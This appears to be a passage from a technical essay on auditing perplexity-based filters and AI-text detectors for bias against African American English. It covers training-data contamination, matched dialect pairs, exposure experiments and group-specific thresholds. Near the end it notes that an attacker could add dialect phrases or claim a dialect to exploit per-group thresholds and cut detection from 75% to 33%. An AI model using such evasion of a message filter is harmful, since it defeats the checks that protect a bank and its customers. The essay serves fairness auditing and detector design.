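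The same search can reveal whether test texts were in the training data. Xu and colleagues cut each benchmark question or passage into overlapping 50-character strings and call the text "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur in the corpus. In SQuAD, a reading test, they found contamination of up to 40%. If the SAE half of a matched pair is in the corpus and the AAE half isn't, the model may predict the SAE half better because it was trained on it, so the auditor should drop that pair.

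Because most developers keep their training data private, an auditor can use counts from an open corpus instead. Michaelov and colleagues tried this for word frequencies, and it hardly changed their results. Raw Common Crawl is less reliable for dialect. Developers filter it before training, and most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured mainstream English, so the raw counts would probably overstate how much AAE a model saw. An auditor can also repeat the audit on an open model such as Pythia, whose training data anyone can count. If the two models rank the messages similarly and show similar dialect gaps, the explanation found for the open model probably applies to the closed one.

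### Matched pairs and a second scoring model

The bank's AAE and SAE messages may differ in subject, so the next step is to score the same messages in both dialects. If the gap disappears, a difference in content, such as subject, caused it. If the gap remains, the wording is the cause, though the dialects' wording differs in more ways than rarity.

Rewriting can itself change a score, so the audit needs a control. *Amplifying, Not Learning* corrected the grammar of essays by non-native writers, which raised the detector's estimated probability of machine authorship by 0.15 to 0.21. The same treatment barely changed the scores of newspaper articles that were already clean, so editing alone did not cause the increase.

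It also helps to check whether larger changes in wording produce larger changes in score. When Park and colleagues sorted their manuscripts by how heavily an editor had revised them, the MAGE detector's score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. With so many pairs, even tiny shifts can be statistically significant, and by conventional standards the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

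Finally, the bank scores the pairs with a second model that learned from a different mix of text. If the dialect gap is much smaller under a model that saw more of the dialect, training frequency becomes a more likely cause. If the gap is similar under both models, the dialect may be inherently harder to predict, or both models may have seen very little of it. Two ordinary web-trained models could easily show similar gaps because both saw little AAE, which is scarce in every open corpus that Deas and colleagues examined.

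The models should otherwise be as similar as possible. *READER* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, using a single threshold for all types of text, became much less accurate when its scoring model changed from Gemma to Qwen, while most other detectors did about as well with either. Gemma and Qwen differ in tokeniser and design as well as training data, so the drop can't be attributed to the training mix. Bhagia and colleagues' six models, which differ only in their training corpora, would give a cleaner comparison.

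### Changing exposure while holding the test texts fixed

The strongest test is to train models that differ only in how much dialect text their training data contains, then score the same unseen matched pairs with each. If rarity causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the amount of dialect text increases. A control model should be trained on the same amount of extra SAE text from similar sources, because any additional training may narrow the gap.

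Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on exam questions. They picked 1,000 questions at random from the 14,042 in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 other questions, adding different combinations of the paraphrases and exact copies. They then estimated how densely the training data covered each test question:

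density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K(x, q)

Here x runs over the n training texts, and K is larger the closer x and q are in meaning, according to an embedding model. Adding an exact copy raised the odds of a correct answer by 87% and lowered perplexity from about 1.80 to 1.64. Adding all three paraphrases lowered perplexity by about 0.15, and most of the drop came from the first (assuming the statistics software's default coding). Questions in denser regions had lower perplexity and higher accuracy.

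Because the 1,000 questions were chosen at random, this is good evidence that exposure lowers perplexity. But the exposure was to near-copies of the test questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model gains from other text in the same dialect. A broader intervention, leaving out all the training questions on one group of subjects (2,000 to 4,000 at a time), changed accuracy only slightly and inconsistently.

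The link between density and perplexity was also less consistent in ordinary pretraining data. For random passages from Pythia's corpus, perplexity fell as density rose when Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated density from the 1,000 nearest passages, but it rose slightly with density when they used a random sample of the corpus. For the MMLU questions, perplexity had no significant relationship with local density (p = 0.95), but it rose with the average distance to the ten nearest passages.

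*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* comes closer to a dialect experiment. It further trained CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, on 30 million tokens of Québec French, half formal and half informal. Perplexity on Québec text fell from 17.24 to 15.99, but perplexity on standard French rose from 8.31 to 9.62. The ratio between them dropped from 2.07 to 1.66, but about two thirds of that drop came from the model getting worse at standard French, which an audit that reported only the ratio would miss. Doubling the new text to 60 million tokens lowered Québec perplexity only slightly more, to 15.67.

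The study also varied the dialect's share directly by replacing up to half of the Québec text with standard French. Perplexity on standard French fell from 9.62 to 8.47, while the model's score on a test of Québec idioms stayed at about 34%.

One result shows why the test texts must stay fixed. When the researchers left literature out of the training mix, perplexity on Québec text fell from 15.91 to 10.46, the best in the study, but the idiom score fell from 33.7% to 28.3%, the worst in that comparison. They attribute the low perplexity to easier test text. They had set aside 5% of each source for testing, so leaving literature out of the training mix probably removed it from the test too.

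Srivastava and Chiang's main experiment shows why a control model matters. They trained Llama 2 further on ordinary German, Italian and Arabic web text, without deliberately including dialect. Before this training, a classifier built on the model's activations correctly identified the intent of German dialect speakers 61.1% of the time. This rose to 65.4% after training on the unaltered text and 71.2% after training on text with random spelling changes. If they had added dialect text and run no controls, they might have credited the whole gain to the dialect. However, they measured accuracy, and the training that improved it most was not the kind most closely linked to better text prediction.

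*Hubble* (2025) offers a design for doing this from the start of training. Its eight core models cover every combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether a set of texts was inserted into the corpus. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted texts less well, so a text's share of the corpus matters as well as the number of times it appears, at least for memorisation.

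A version for AAE could insert the same number of AAE tokens into both corpora and give the control models SAE instead. Taking that AAE from the web could do harm that perplexity would not measure. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4, a web corpus, may be inappropriate for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes.

### A separate threshold for each group

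An operator can adjust for differences in how a score treats groups without knowing their cause. The bank can collect harmless messages from each group, set a threshold at the 99th percentile of that group's scores and check it on other messages from the same group. Converting each score to a percentile among the group's harmless messages and then using a single cutoff has the same effect.

Setting the threshold by group equalises false positive rates but not necessarily detection rates. In the hypothetical figures below, harmless SAE messages have a mean surprisal of 3.0 nats and harmless AAE messages 3.56 nats. The difference of 0.56 nats is the gap Yang measured on reasoning questions. Attack messages are mostly gibberish and average 4.5 nats, whichever group the bank assigns the sender to. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

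| Group and threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 4.16 nats | 1% | 75% |
| AAE, same threshold | 11% | 75% |
| AAE, own threshold of 4.72 | 1% | 33% |

The separate threshold removes nearly all the extra false alarms but misses two thirds of the attacks. Detection would stay at 75% only if attacks from the AAE group also scored 0.56 nats higher, as they might if attackers wrote ordinary sentences in the dialect. The bank needs examples of attacks from both groups to tell whether they do.

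*BAID* (2025) obtained such examples for machine-text detectors by having a model rewrite human documents from the perspective of the original author's group. The detectors detected these rewrites at similarly high rates across groups. But a model prompted to write like a group may imitate it only roughly, so the real differences could be larger.

Group thresholds also need a group label for every message. Dialect classifiers are unreliable, and asking customers about their dialect would be intrusive. An attacker could exploit either method by adding a few AAE phrases or ticking a box, which in the example would lower the chance of being caught from 75% to 33%.

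The amount of data also limits how precisely the threshold can be set. If the bank has 200 harmless AAE messages and uses half of them to set the threshold, the 99th percentile is roughly the highest of 100 scores. A threshold at that score flags 1% of new harmless messages on average, but there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%.

A flag can be more reliable in one group than in another even when their error rates are equal. For example, if both groups have a 1% false positive rate and a 75% detection rate, but attacks make up 1% of messages in the first group and 0.1% in the second, then 43% of flags are correct in the first group and 7% in the second. Calibrating the scores so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups would make the error rates unequal again.

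### Results from adjusted thresholds

In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) tested group thresholds on nine detectors. They divided texts into 60 subgroups by length, formality, positive or negative sentiment, and a personality type that a classifier inferred from the writing. Their method, FairOPT, starts every subgroup at the same threshold, then adjusts each subgroup's threshold to improve accuracy. It stops when all subgroups meet minimum standards and the differences between them are small enough.

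| Measure | Single threshold of 0.5 | FairOPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest false positive rates | 0.947 | 0.431 |
| Gap between highest and lowest shares flagged | 0.973 | 0.677 |
| Accuracy | 0.638 | 0.634 |

The gap in false positive rates halved with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy was already poor, given that half of the texts were machine-written and guessing would score 0.5. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from treating subgroups differently. In a simpler version with 15 subgroups, every threshold FairOPT learned was between 0.97 and 1.00. A single threshold of 0.98 for everyone would also have reduced false positives, but Jung and colleagues compared their method only with single thresholds of 0.5 and 0.29. The 4,779 test texts come to about 80 per subgroup, roughly 40 of them human-written, so chance alone could produce a large gap between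 the highest and lowest of the 60 subgroups' false positive rates. None of the subgroups was based on dialect or first language.

*MoSEs* (2025) avoids fixed groups by estimating a threshold for each text from its features, such as linguistic statistics and a compressed embedding. A logistic regression learns which threshold best separates human from machine text for texts with those features. The method doesn't need information about the author, but it still needs enough similar examples to set the threshold, and a writer can change the features.

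No threshold can separate texts whose scores overlap. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, recalibrating a detector on formal essays by native speakers cut the share it wrongly flagged from 68% to 42%. But aggressive versions of this training raised the rate for another group of writers to as much as 80%. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar AI models, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing.

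In the same study, false positive rates were near zero on AAE interviews and other dialect text, at a threshold that caught 90% of machine-written text from a familiar domain. A school using such a detector would gain little from a separate AAE threshold and should first check for false positives among its most formal writers. A bank that flags high-surprisal text has more reason to check for them among customers who write in AAE.
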